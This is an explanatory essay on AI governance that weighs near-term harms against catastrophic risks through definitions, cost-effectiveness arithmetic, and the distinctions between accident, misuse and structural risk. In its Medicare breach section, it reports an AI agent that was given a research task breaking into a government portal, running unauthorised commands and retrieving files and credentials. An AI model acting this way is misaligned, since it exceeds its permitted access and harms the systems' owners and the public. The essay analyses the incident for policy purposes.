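# Near-term and long-term catastrophic risks from AI as targets for governance

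## What is being compared, and what governance can target

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and commitments through which governments, companies and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about whether it should first address the harms that AI systems cause now, mostly to particular people in particular places, or large dangers that could end in catastrophe, most of which have not happened yet.

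Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a city's screening software wrongly marks a woman as ineligible for housing benefit. She falls behind on the rent and spends months looking for somebody who can explain the refusal. In the second, attackers use an AI model to find flaws in the control software of several power grids, and shut the grids down together in winter. Hospitals run on generators until the fuel is gone. The blackout is worse, but a regulator deciding which to address first with one budget also has to consider that wrong refusals happen every week, while this blackout may never happen. The regulator may also know exactly how to fix the screening software and have little idea how to stop the attackers.

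Fear of large dangers from AI is older than research on its role in discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this fear from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began to treat the subject systematically in 2002. The later research developed largely separately, with different methods and often a different moral outlook, and by 2023 the two camps were arguing in public.

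### Harm, risk and catastrophe

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists harms ranging from injury and disruption of critical infrastructure to violations of rights and damage to property, communities or the environment. The list covers both cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, calls an event an AI incident if such harm has occurred and an AI hazard if it plausibly could occur.

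Risk adds uncertainty. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same words in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments commissioned. Neither text explains how to combine the two. The usual answer is to multiply. In Kasirzadeh's example, a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. (Kasirzadeh also lists three looser uses of "risk": the unwanted event, its cause, and its probability alone. An argument in which one side means the probability and the other means the product won't get far.)

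"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York now uses the same figures, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes with more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On their severity scale, California's 50 casualties would count only as "substantial" and its $1 billion as "severe".

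Other authors set the threshold much higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, reserve "global catastrophic risk" for around 100 million deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, so a blackout across the whole United States would not qualify. Anyone who quotes a probability of catastrophe therefore needs to state the threshold. Forecasting tournaments that set theirs at 800 million deaths produced far lower probabilities than the 272 experts did, and Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to the definition.

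Besides setting a minimum size, California's law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. People direct the grid attack above, so it might fall outside the definition no matter how many died. Under the EU's Act, a "serious incident" can be a single death or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the refused benefit could qualify.

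Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity's potential to thrive could not recover. The US Congress chose a narrower definition in 2022. In *Title 6* (govinfo), the part of the federal code on domestic security, the term covers only extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only under the broader definition.

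"Systemic risk" is the most confusing term because it currently has three meanings. In finance, it means the collapse of a whole system through connected failures (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*). In the EU's AI Act, it means a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market or society and can spread at scale. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, and exclude those that come directly from what AI can do. So a model that helps somebody make a nerve agent poses a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues classify that risk as malicious use. A clearer name for the first meaning is "systemic instability", a state in which connected institutions or infrastructures can no longer absorb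 ordinary shocks.

### What governance can act on

Governance includes law, technical standards, liability (whoever caused a harm pays for it afterwards), treaties between states, and voluntary commitments by companies. These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts were voluntary, but California law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they incorporate national and international standards.

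A rule can target a model's capability, meaning what the model is able to do. Capability is hard to measure before training, so California's law uses a stand-in, more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and has large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A rule can also target a use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists high-risk categories that include critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services and benefits, which covers the housing case.

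Rules can also target specific actors. California, for example, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Rules can change incentives as well. Saeri and colleagues name liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on others. A government can also build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, without regulating the AI itself.

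| What the rule acts on | Wrongly refused benefit | AI-assisted attack on power grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Very little: crude software can make this mistake | Limits on how well widely available models exploit software flaws |
| Use | Human review of refusals, with reasons | Very little: the attack is already a crime |
| Actor | Duties on agencies that buy screening software | Duties on model developers and grid operators |
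| Incentive | Compensation for wrongly refused applicants | Liability or insurance for developers and operators |
| Ability to recover | Quick appeals, emergency payments | Spare transformers, manual controls, rehearsals |

A rule about how AI is used directly addresses the refusal but does little to prevent the attack, because people who want to black out a city won't follow it. Spare transformers would help after an attack or an ice storm, so they would be useful even if nobody ever attacks the grid with AI.

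### Benefit per unit of effort

With a fixed budget, the natural thing to compare is how much harm each dollar prevents:

benefit per unit of effort = (probability before − probability after) × loss / cost

"Before" and "after" mean before and after the measure the regulator is considering, and both probabilities cover the same period, such as a year. Spare transformers reduce the loss from an attack but leave its probability roughly the same. To include them, the regulator can divide the reduction in probability × loss by the cost of the measure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared biological threats in a similar way, weighing small attacks against human extinction by frequency, lives lost, achievable reduction and cost.

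Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the regulator's two programmes costs $10 million. The screening software has a 60% chance of producing a wave of wrong refusals this year, which would cost applicants $200 million in lost payments, debts and evictions. Audits and a working appeals desk would cut that chance to 10%. The grid attack has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost $100 billion. Its expected cost is therefore much larger, at $1 billion against $120 million. But the $10 million would have to be spread across hundreds of utilities to protect them against attackers whom nobody can identify, so suppose it only lowers the chance of an attack to 0.95%.

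| | Probability before | Probability after | Loss | Cost | Harm prevented per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 60% | 10% | $200 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Grid attack, hard to reduce | 1% | 0.95% | $100 billion | $10 million | $5 |
| Grid attack, easier to reduce | 1% | 0.80% | $100 billion | $10 million | $20 |

The refusals are the better target by two to one. Suppose instead that the attackers depend on a handful of models, and that spending the same $10 million on safeguards at the companies that make them lowers the chance to 0.80%. The grid is then the better target by the same ratio, and the two would be equal at 0.90%.

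At 0.95% a year the attack happens about once in 105 years, and at 0.80% about once in 125, so a regulator could not tell the two rates apart from a lifetime of experience. The appeals desk, by contrast, can check a sample of refusals and know within a year whether it is working.

### Which terms the parties dispute

The probability of a wrong refusal comes from counting, while the probability of a catastrophe comes from judgement and chains of assumptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are unusually open about theirs. One of their estimates comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. For another, they start with the accident rate in research on dangerous pathogens, scale it up for deliberate misuse and for work outside the United States, and assume that one resulting pandemic in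 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction probability of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million per year. The survey's 2%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is between 270 and 13,600 times higher.

How likely a catastrophe is and how much governance can lower that probability are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Somebody can think a catastrophe is likely and also think that regulators can do almost nothing about it. There is little evidence on governability, meaning how far feasible rules and institutions can reduce a risk for a given effort. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for probabilities with and without "pragmatic" mitigation, but they didn't specify what the mitigation would involve or cost, so the answers can't be used to estimate benefit per dollar.

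The size of the loss matters too. If we count all the people who would otherwise live in the future, the loss from extinction is so large that it can outweigh a tiny probability, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for working on extinction is strongest when the loss is counted this way. The planner modelled in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the chance of doom were only about 1%, in line with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates. But the planner gets a certain good outcome in return. Real safety programmes offer a partial reduction in risk of unknown size, so the 10% figure doesn't measure their value.

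At the other end of the scale, dollars are a poor measure of a wrongful refusal. Someone who thinks the city owes applicants a fair decision won't agree that saving enough money elsewhere makes up for refusing them wrongly.

Critics of regulation argue that its cost includes the benefits people would lose if rules slowed AI down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes one of them, McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is "no consensus" on its existential risks. The paper replies that precaution in international law calls for cost-effectiveness, which means choosing the least costly way to reach a goal rather than weighing costs against benefits. That may be right as law, but while it helps regulators choose between two ways of protecting the grid, it doesn't help them choose between the grid and the benefits office, because there the goal itself is in question.

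The formula also treats the two cases as unrelated, which some people dispute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one such argument. On this argument, AI poses an existential risk only through human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own. The last step is the weak one, as the paper suggests. Ordinary work on human failings might lower the risk but leave most of it in place, in which case a regulator could do more good by spending the next dollar directly on preventing the catastrophe.

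Two claims about priority each concern a part of this calculation. The first is that strategic risks are easier to govern than tactical ones. Strategic risks depend on the choices of a few powerful actors, such as states and leading AI companies, and how they compete. Tactical risks come from a particular use, user or system, and regulators deal with them case by case. If the claim is true, a dollar spent on governance reduces probability more when there are few actors, as in the example of the grid attackers who depended on a handful of models.

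The other claim is that small harms can accumulate into systemic instability and therefore deserve priority. Kasirzadeh proposes a version of this for the worst outcomes, in which many lesser disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. If this is right, the $200 million in the example is too low, because each wave of wrong refusals also accounts for a small share of a far larger loss. That still wouldn't establish that small harms deserve priority, because a dollar spent on preventing them might do less to avert a collapse than a dollar spent on the grid.

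## Near-term or long-term, local or structural

The attack on the power grids has features of both "near-term" and "long-term" risks. Attackers might manage it next winter with existing models, which sounds near-term. But it would be enormous and has never happened before, and people usually describe long-term risks that way.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found the same muddle in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* when they compared how researchers define the two terms. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, for example, describes near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Because the first definition is about dates and the second is about what AI can do, a harm that today's software will cause in twenty years, and that nobody has noticed yet, fits neither.

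### Four distinctions in one pair of words

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four aspects of AI issues. Capability is whether a harm comes from existing AI systems or much more advanced ones. Timing is whether society feels the impacts immediately or much further into the future. Certainty is how well people understand an impact, and extremity is how large it is. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be high on one and low on another.

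Some researchers plot work on AI by the capability of the systems studied and the timing of their impacts. They place the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, among those concerned with the immediate impacts of current systems. They themselves study what current or slightly better systems will do to society over the medium and long term, because they think others have neglected this. For instance, unfair decisions by today's algorithms might leave inequalities that nobody can reverse, and software that depends on personal data may be changing what people expect to keep private.

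Certainty and extremity have less to do with time. They are reasons people give for choosing a topic, and they often conflict, since the largest harms tend to be the least certain. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could work on the problem productively before reaching the planet, although the remark sounds like one about dates.

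An exchange from 2016 went wrong in this way. Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was to work on now. Those are the loss and the achievable reduction in risk in the benefit-per-dollar formula, and a survey about dates settles neither of them. (Some disagreements are moral instead. Somebody who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may work on unfair algorithms whatever they believe about the speed of AI progress.)

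The labels don't even describe timing well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that "near-term" problems such as discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade, "if not already". They also think the labels are insulting, because "near-term" suggests that the people who care about such harms are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the other side.

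The terms "near-term" and "long-term" can still be used with narrower meanings. Near-term harm is harm that current or imminent AI systems cause or could soon cause. Long-term risk is possible harm that depends on more capable AI or on effects that take years to unfold. Neither definition depends on how large or certain the harm is. One system can also produce both kinds. Benefits software might refuse a woman's claim this week and, over twenty years, discourage a whole district from applying.

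A regulator also needs to know how far a harm would spread and whose behaviour would have to change to prevent it. Local harm stays with identifiable people, organisations or places and can usually be traced to one system or use, while system-wide harm is not confined in this way. How far a harm spreads is separate from how severe it is. A plane crash that kills 300 people is terrible but local, while a slight rise in everybody's borrowing costs is system-wide but only a nuisance for most people.

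### One agent, or the conditions many agents face

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had used "accident" for "unintended and harmful behavior" by machine-learning systems, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse meant using AI unethically, usually with malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective on how technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how these in turn affect what people do with technology.

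Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Railway timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, the war resulted largely from defensive decisions that governments made under uncertainty, and the railways made those decisions more dangerous. The railways did not malfunction, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for proving that it caused the war.

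To tell whether a risk comes from structure or from an individual agent, they imagine changing one agent's behavior. For example, the police might deter a malicious user, or an engineer might become more careful. If the risk then falls sharply, the misuse or accident perspective was probably adequate. If it stays much the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

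AI can make harm more likely by changing the conditions in which states and people act. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI helps a state find submarines and mobile missiles by processing more sensor data, a rival that only wants to defend itself may fear losing those weapons and escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see similar mechanisms in monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy.

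Influence also runs from structure to AI, and here their example is the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They were afraid that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote this in February 2019, before the final crash report.)

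Their test gives different answers for this crash and for the risk of such crashes. The pedestrian would probably have lived if those engineers had left the brake on, so one agent's behaviour was decisive in that crash. But more careful engineers in the same jobs would face the same pressure from the chief executive and the market, and engineers at rival companies would face that market pressure too. Replacing the engineers might therefore barely change the risk of such crashes. Regulators write rules for kinds of events, so they should apply the test to the risk rather than to the single crash.

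Who counts as "one agent" also matters. A regulator is one agent, and it could have required the brake to stay on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count such a rule as a change to the structure, because it would bind every company at once and no engineer would lose ground by obeying it. So a structural risk can still be fixable. They think the biggest obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack money and competence. Fixing structural risks between countries is harder because no authority stands above all of them.

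Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter version of the test. It defines structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. The paper calls these "a much bigger category" but focuses on misuse and misalignment (AI knowingly acting against its developer's intent), because a developer can do much less on its own about incentives and norms. This focus is reasonable for a company, but it leaves structural risks for others to address.

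### Sorting structural risks

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three categories. One category, "antecedent structural causes", covers conditions that lead people to build or release AI dangerously, such as a race between companies in which one releases an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly. Kilian also includes the custom of publishing software openly, which long predates today's models. If a powerful model is published this way, a hostile state can obtain it on the day of release, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training.

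"Antecedent AI system causes" start with the technology. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that may push people towards more extreme views and AI-assisted design of a bioweapon. The last category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers causes that strengthen each other. In Kilian's account, China's programme to merge civilian and military research deepened American distrust, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. The restrictions created a black market in chips and accelerated China's own chip-making. Each government could then see the other's actions as new reasons for rivalry.

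The loops are a useful addition, since a rule aimed at one side of a loop may provoke the other. The boundaries between the categories are less convincing. Kilian admits that choosing the starting point is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and the bioweapon looks out of place among the structural risks, because that chain ends with somebody trying to commit mass murder, a clear case of misuse. The structural part is that AI lowers the skill required, so more people could do it. But by that standard nearly every AI risk has a structural part, as Kilian says, so the category doesn't help separate one risk from another.

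*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) avoids the problem by treating structure as a perspective rather than a list of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. A regulator with a fixed budget has to answer the same questions. Cause is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, like Prunkl and Whittlestone's four distinctions.

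### Whether negligence is an accident

The AI researcher David Krueger wants people to stop dividing AI's existential risks ("x-risks") into accidents and misuse. He makes his case in Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, because he thinks that's the default for any unregulated technology that can do great harm to outsiders. If a disaster follows, calling it an "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted it, which excuses the developers, while calling it "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger concludes that most existential risk from AI fits neither word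 and is more like climate change. He later added that he mainly objects to using the two words as if they covered everything.

Several replies to Krueger disputed what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with obvious risks that nobody reduced, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it sounds as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he feared that blaming developers leads people to think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

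Steven Byrnes defended the distinction itself, arguing that people need a way to separate an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes from one that does so because its operators wanted it to. He finds that newcomers keep assuming he means the second kind, even after he has explained many times that he means the first. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident.

Krueger is right about how some writers use the word "accident". Grey and Segerie define accidents as harm that occurs even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices", and they give the *Challenger* space shuttle as an example. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same disaster, along with Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, to show how organisations drift towards failure, and argues that AI developers face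 the same pressures. Someone who read only Grey and Segerie's account of *Challenger* might conclude that the remedy is better engineering, but the account in *The Normalization of Deviance* suggests that good engineers won't be enough.

Byrnes is right too, because intent matters a great deal for prevention. A warning label may help a careless user and is useless against a terrorist. The trouble comes from having only two boxes. A comment under Clarke's post borrows a finer scale from law:

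- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know

The Uber engineers knew that they had switched the brake off and, according to another comment under the same post, it is hard to imagine that they didn't realise this would probably make the car less safe. That looks like recklessness, but the scale only measures a person's state of mind. It helps a court decide whom to blame and doesn't help a regulator judge whether replacing that person would make the next crash less likely. The engineers could have been reckless and also under pressure that would have led almost anyone to do the same, so Shah's worry and Krueger's can both be justified in the same case.

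Like the OECD, safety engineers distinguish hazards from the harm itself, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains. This lets them act before anyone settles who is to blame. The disabled brake was a hazard on every trip, including those on which the car hit nobody. An inspector could have found it and had it switched back on without knowing whether the car's engineers were reckless, frightened or both.

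### Five cases on every axis

The table applies all six distinctions to five cases. Many of the entries are judgements, and those for the bank run and the bioweapon are rough.

| Case | AI involved | When harm arrives | Certainty | Extremity | Scope | Would changing one agent cut the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased hiring software | Current, often simple | Now, then over whole careers | High | Low per decision, but many decisions | Local, wider if employers share a supplier | Mostly yes: the supplier or employer |
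| Bank run driven by similar trading systems | Current | Within hours of the first sales | Plausible mechanism, unknown odds | Severe, possibly catastrophic | System-wide | No: the others still sell |
| AI-assisted bioweapon | Current or somewhat better | Any year, or never | Low | Up to extinction | Potentially worldwide | Yes if few people could do it, no if many could |
| Job loss | Current and better | Over years | High for some loss, low for the total | Mild to severe | System-wide | No: competitors still automate |
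| Breach of the Medicare portal | Experimental model from 2026 | Already happened | High, with details in dispute | Low | Local | Mostly yes: the developer |

The scope of harm from hiring software depends on how many employers use the same system, so it can change even when the software doesn't. An applicant whom one system wrongly rejects can try elsewhere if every large employer in a city buys from a different supplier, but will face the same error at all of them if they share one.

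The bank run could start with a dozen investment funds whose trading systems learned from the same data. On a bad morning in the markets, all of them sell the same bonds. The price falls, a bank that holds many of these bonds looks weak, and its customers rush to take their money out. A fund with a different system might save itself but wouldn't save the bank. Each system works as its owner intended, and none has to be more advanced than those in use now. If the panic spread to other banks, losses could pass the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used as one threshold for catastrophe.

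Job loss has a similar cause but happens much more slowly. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, a paper on the European Commission's Futurium website, describes firms that each rationally decide to automate or cut costs. Together, these decisions raise output while fewer people share in the income. A company that keeps its staff can protect them only as long as its customers don't leave for a cheaper rival.

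The bioweapon changes category as capability grows. If only a handful of people had the skill and the motive, arresting one of them would cut the risk a good deal. If AI puts the skill within reach of tens of thousands, one arrest achieves little, and the problem starts to look like the avalanche. Kilian gives a chemical example of how quickly a barrier can fall: people deliberately repurposed an AI system built for drug discovery, and it generated thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. (Designing a molecule is a long way from making and releasing it, so the example shows that one step got easier, not the whole attack.)

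### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, something people had long considered a distant risk happened at an Australian government portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which covers Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 am Australian time on 19 June, though some reports give the date as 18 June. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had just failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

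Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a compilation of press reports and company statements, describes an agent given the harmless task of researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the figures. OpenAI says the agent then ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, none of which the company had authorised. OpenAI also says the agent accessed no individual records.

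An AI system breaking into a government server because it couldn't find a statistic would have seemed a long-term issue to most of the writers whom Prunkl and Whittlestone surveyed in 2020, since it required AI much more advanced than anything then in use. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) described such a break-in as the first known case of an AI agent hacking into a government website. In six years, a speculative risk had become one that existing AI posed and that a parliament could request documents about, though it still wasn't large. A risk labelled "long-term" because it requires more advanced AI stops being long-term when that AI arrives, and nobody can be sure of the date in advance.

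The breach weakens Ng's comparison with Mars, at least for this kind of failure, because people can now investigate a real case and test safeguards against it. It doesn't prove that catastrophic versions of the failure will follow.

The details of a risk can stay uncertain even after it has materialised. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the cybersecurity news site The Record examined archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had let guests in without a password. Perhaps the agent only did what the site allowed, though this wouldn't obviously explain the commands that OpenAI later described. In its first email to the government, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but its later public account included credentials among the things the agent retrieved. By early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's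 logs.

OpenAI could have contained its agent, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have closed the hole. Either change would probably have stopped this breach, but securing one portal would leave other systems exposed. By OpenAI's account, its agents also got into systems at two state agencies that summer. Better containment at OpenAI would protect all of these systems from its agents, but not from another developer's. If companies gain an advantage by testing agents with fewer safeguards, a rule for OpenAI alone would leave other developers under the same pressure as the Uber engineers.

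Whether the break-in was legally an accident depends on what OpenAI should have known by June. The research lab Transluce linked OpenAI to groups of agents that used familiar hacking techniques to probe the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. If OpenAI could have noticed that activity at the time, the break-in is better described as negligence.

The delay afterwards involved more ordinary human choices. In July, news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked a startup during a test, according to the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*. OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier runs and had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days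 after OpenAI sent the email, Information Age reports.

*Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Australian government announced plans in November for compulsory reporting of AI breaches and a new regulator. The plans include "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to report could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its email, but not the nearly eight weeks before that, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. To shorten that earlier period, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents.

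### Choosing what to aim at

The cause of a risk matters most when a government chooses what kind of rule to write. If better behaviour by one agent would remove most of the risk, the government can put duties on that agent, such as the supplier of biased hiring software. If others would continue the risky behaviour even after one agent stopped, the rule has to bind all of them or change their incentives. For example, persuading a single fund to be careful would achieve very little, but a bank supervisor could limit how much the whole market relies on similar trading systems.

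A risk's scope helps settle who should write the rule. A city can fix its own benefits office, but it can't stop an epidemic that began abroad. The claim that strategic risks are easier to govern than tactical ones depends on both scope and cause, because it relies on a few actors controlling a large risk and on someone being able to get them to change together.

Capability determines whether rules for frontier developers can cover a harm. California's computing threshold would miss crude hiring software and probably most trading systems. Certainty affects how soon a regulator can tell whether a rule works, as with the appeals desk and the power grids. Extremity should be counted as the size of the loss.

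How soon a danger will arrive is a poor guide on its own to which danger governments should address first, because some remedies take much longer than others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that an international norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish those who cross them. If establishing a norm takes fifteen years, governments may have to start on a danger fifteen years away before one that is two years away but that an agency can fix in a month.

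Near-term risks can therefore be of any size. The bank run needs only current AI and could be over in a week, and Kilian thinks that rivalry between states over AI is a nearer and more pressing challenge to international security than accidents or malicious users. Some long-term harms fall short of catastrophe. People might gradually get used to having less privacy, for example, and be somewhat worse off for decades without any collapse. Such losses could still contribute to a catastrophe, but this has to be shown. They would do so through what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative pathway, in which harms build up, rather than a decisive one, in which a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe.

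More advanced AI can also cause ordinary harm. Ten years from now, the city might replace its screening software with a model far more capable than any available today, and the new model might wrongly refuse the same woman the same housing benefit.

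## Are strategic risks easier to govern than tactical ones?

"Strategic" and "tactical" have no settled meaning in writing on AI risk, so the claim that strategic risks are easier to govern can mean several things. Soldiers use "tactics" for winning a battle and "strategy" for winning the war. Companies use "strategic risk" for losses from bad business decisions, poor execution or responding too slowly to change. This is close to the definition in the OCC's *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019), a handbook for US bank examiners.

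Advisers to company boards apply the corporate meaning of "strategic" to AI. NACD's *Shift Your Focus to Strategic AI Risks* (2024), an article for company directors, contrasts strategic risks with operational ones such as poor data security and biased data. FTI Consulting's *Redefining AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a company that does too little with AI and stops being competitive. Researchers use the word differently. In the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, "strategic parameters" are features of the world, such as who is likely to build advanced AI, that determine which policies could work.

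An action that lowers strategic risk in the corporate sense can raise it in the sense that matters for governance. A leading AI company that rushes out a model to avoid falling behind lowers its own strategic risk, as FTI Consulting uses the term, but it also speeds up a race between a few powerful actors, which is a strategic risk in the governance sense. Tactical risks, in that same governance sense, are the ones that regulators deal with case by case.

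Only some structural risks are strategic. Kilian argues that unchecked AI development can destabilise trust and erode people's control over decisions. Loss of trust and job loss are both structural risks, but they result from millions of decisions by employers, customers and voters, which no small group could settle. A race between two states to build the most capable AI is structural because each side responds to pressure from the other, and strategic because two leaders could in principle stop it. Job loss is neither strategic nor tactical, so even if strategic risks are easier to govern than tactical ones, a government could not infer from this how hard job loss is to govern.

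### What makes a risk governable

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's four conditions for an international norm (a shared definition, agreed limits, monitoring and punishment) also apply to domestic rules. Two further conditions matter when comparing strategic with tactical risks: the actors have to be few enough to deal with, and failures have to be frequent and visible enough for people to learn from them and improve the rules.

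Speed limits meet most of these conditions. Nearly everyone agrees that fast driving kills people, signs show the limit, cameras measure speed, and courts can take away licences. Crash statistics are published every year, and a town can lower the limit on a dangerous road. But there are millions of drivers, and many of them speed. A rule can evidently be worth having without meeting every condition.

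The number of actors matters partly because each one bears a smaller share of a common harm as the group grows. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes models in which a shortcut brings one actor a fixed gain and does a fixed amount of harm, which everyone shares. Suppose the gain is $10 million and the harm is $50 million. With three companies, each bears almost $17 million of the harm, so a company that takes the shortcut loses money. With ten, each bears only $5 million, so every company has a reason to take the shortcut, but if all ten do, each ends up $40 million worse off.

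Even a small group needs some way to keep its members honest. Dasdan works out when an agreement can survive with nobody to enforce it except the members. Suppose they all comply until they catch somebody cheating, and then go back to doing as they please for good. Complying pays for a member if

G / v ≤ ψ × δ / (1 − δ)

Here G is what the member would gain from one year of cheating while the others comply, and v is how much better off it is each year under the agreement than in a free-for-all. The chance that the others notice a year of cheating is ψ, and δ is how much the member values next year compared with this one. All later years together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times this year, so the right-hand side, multiplied by v, is what the member can expect to lose by cheating.

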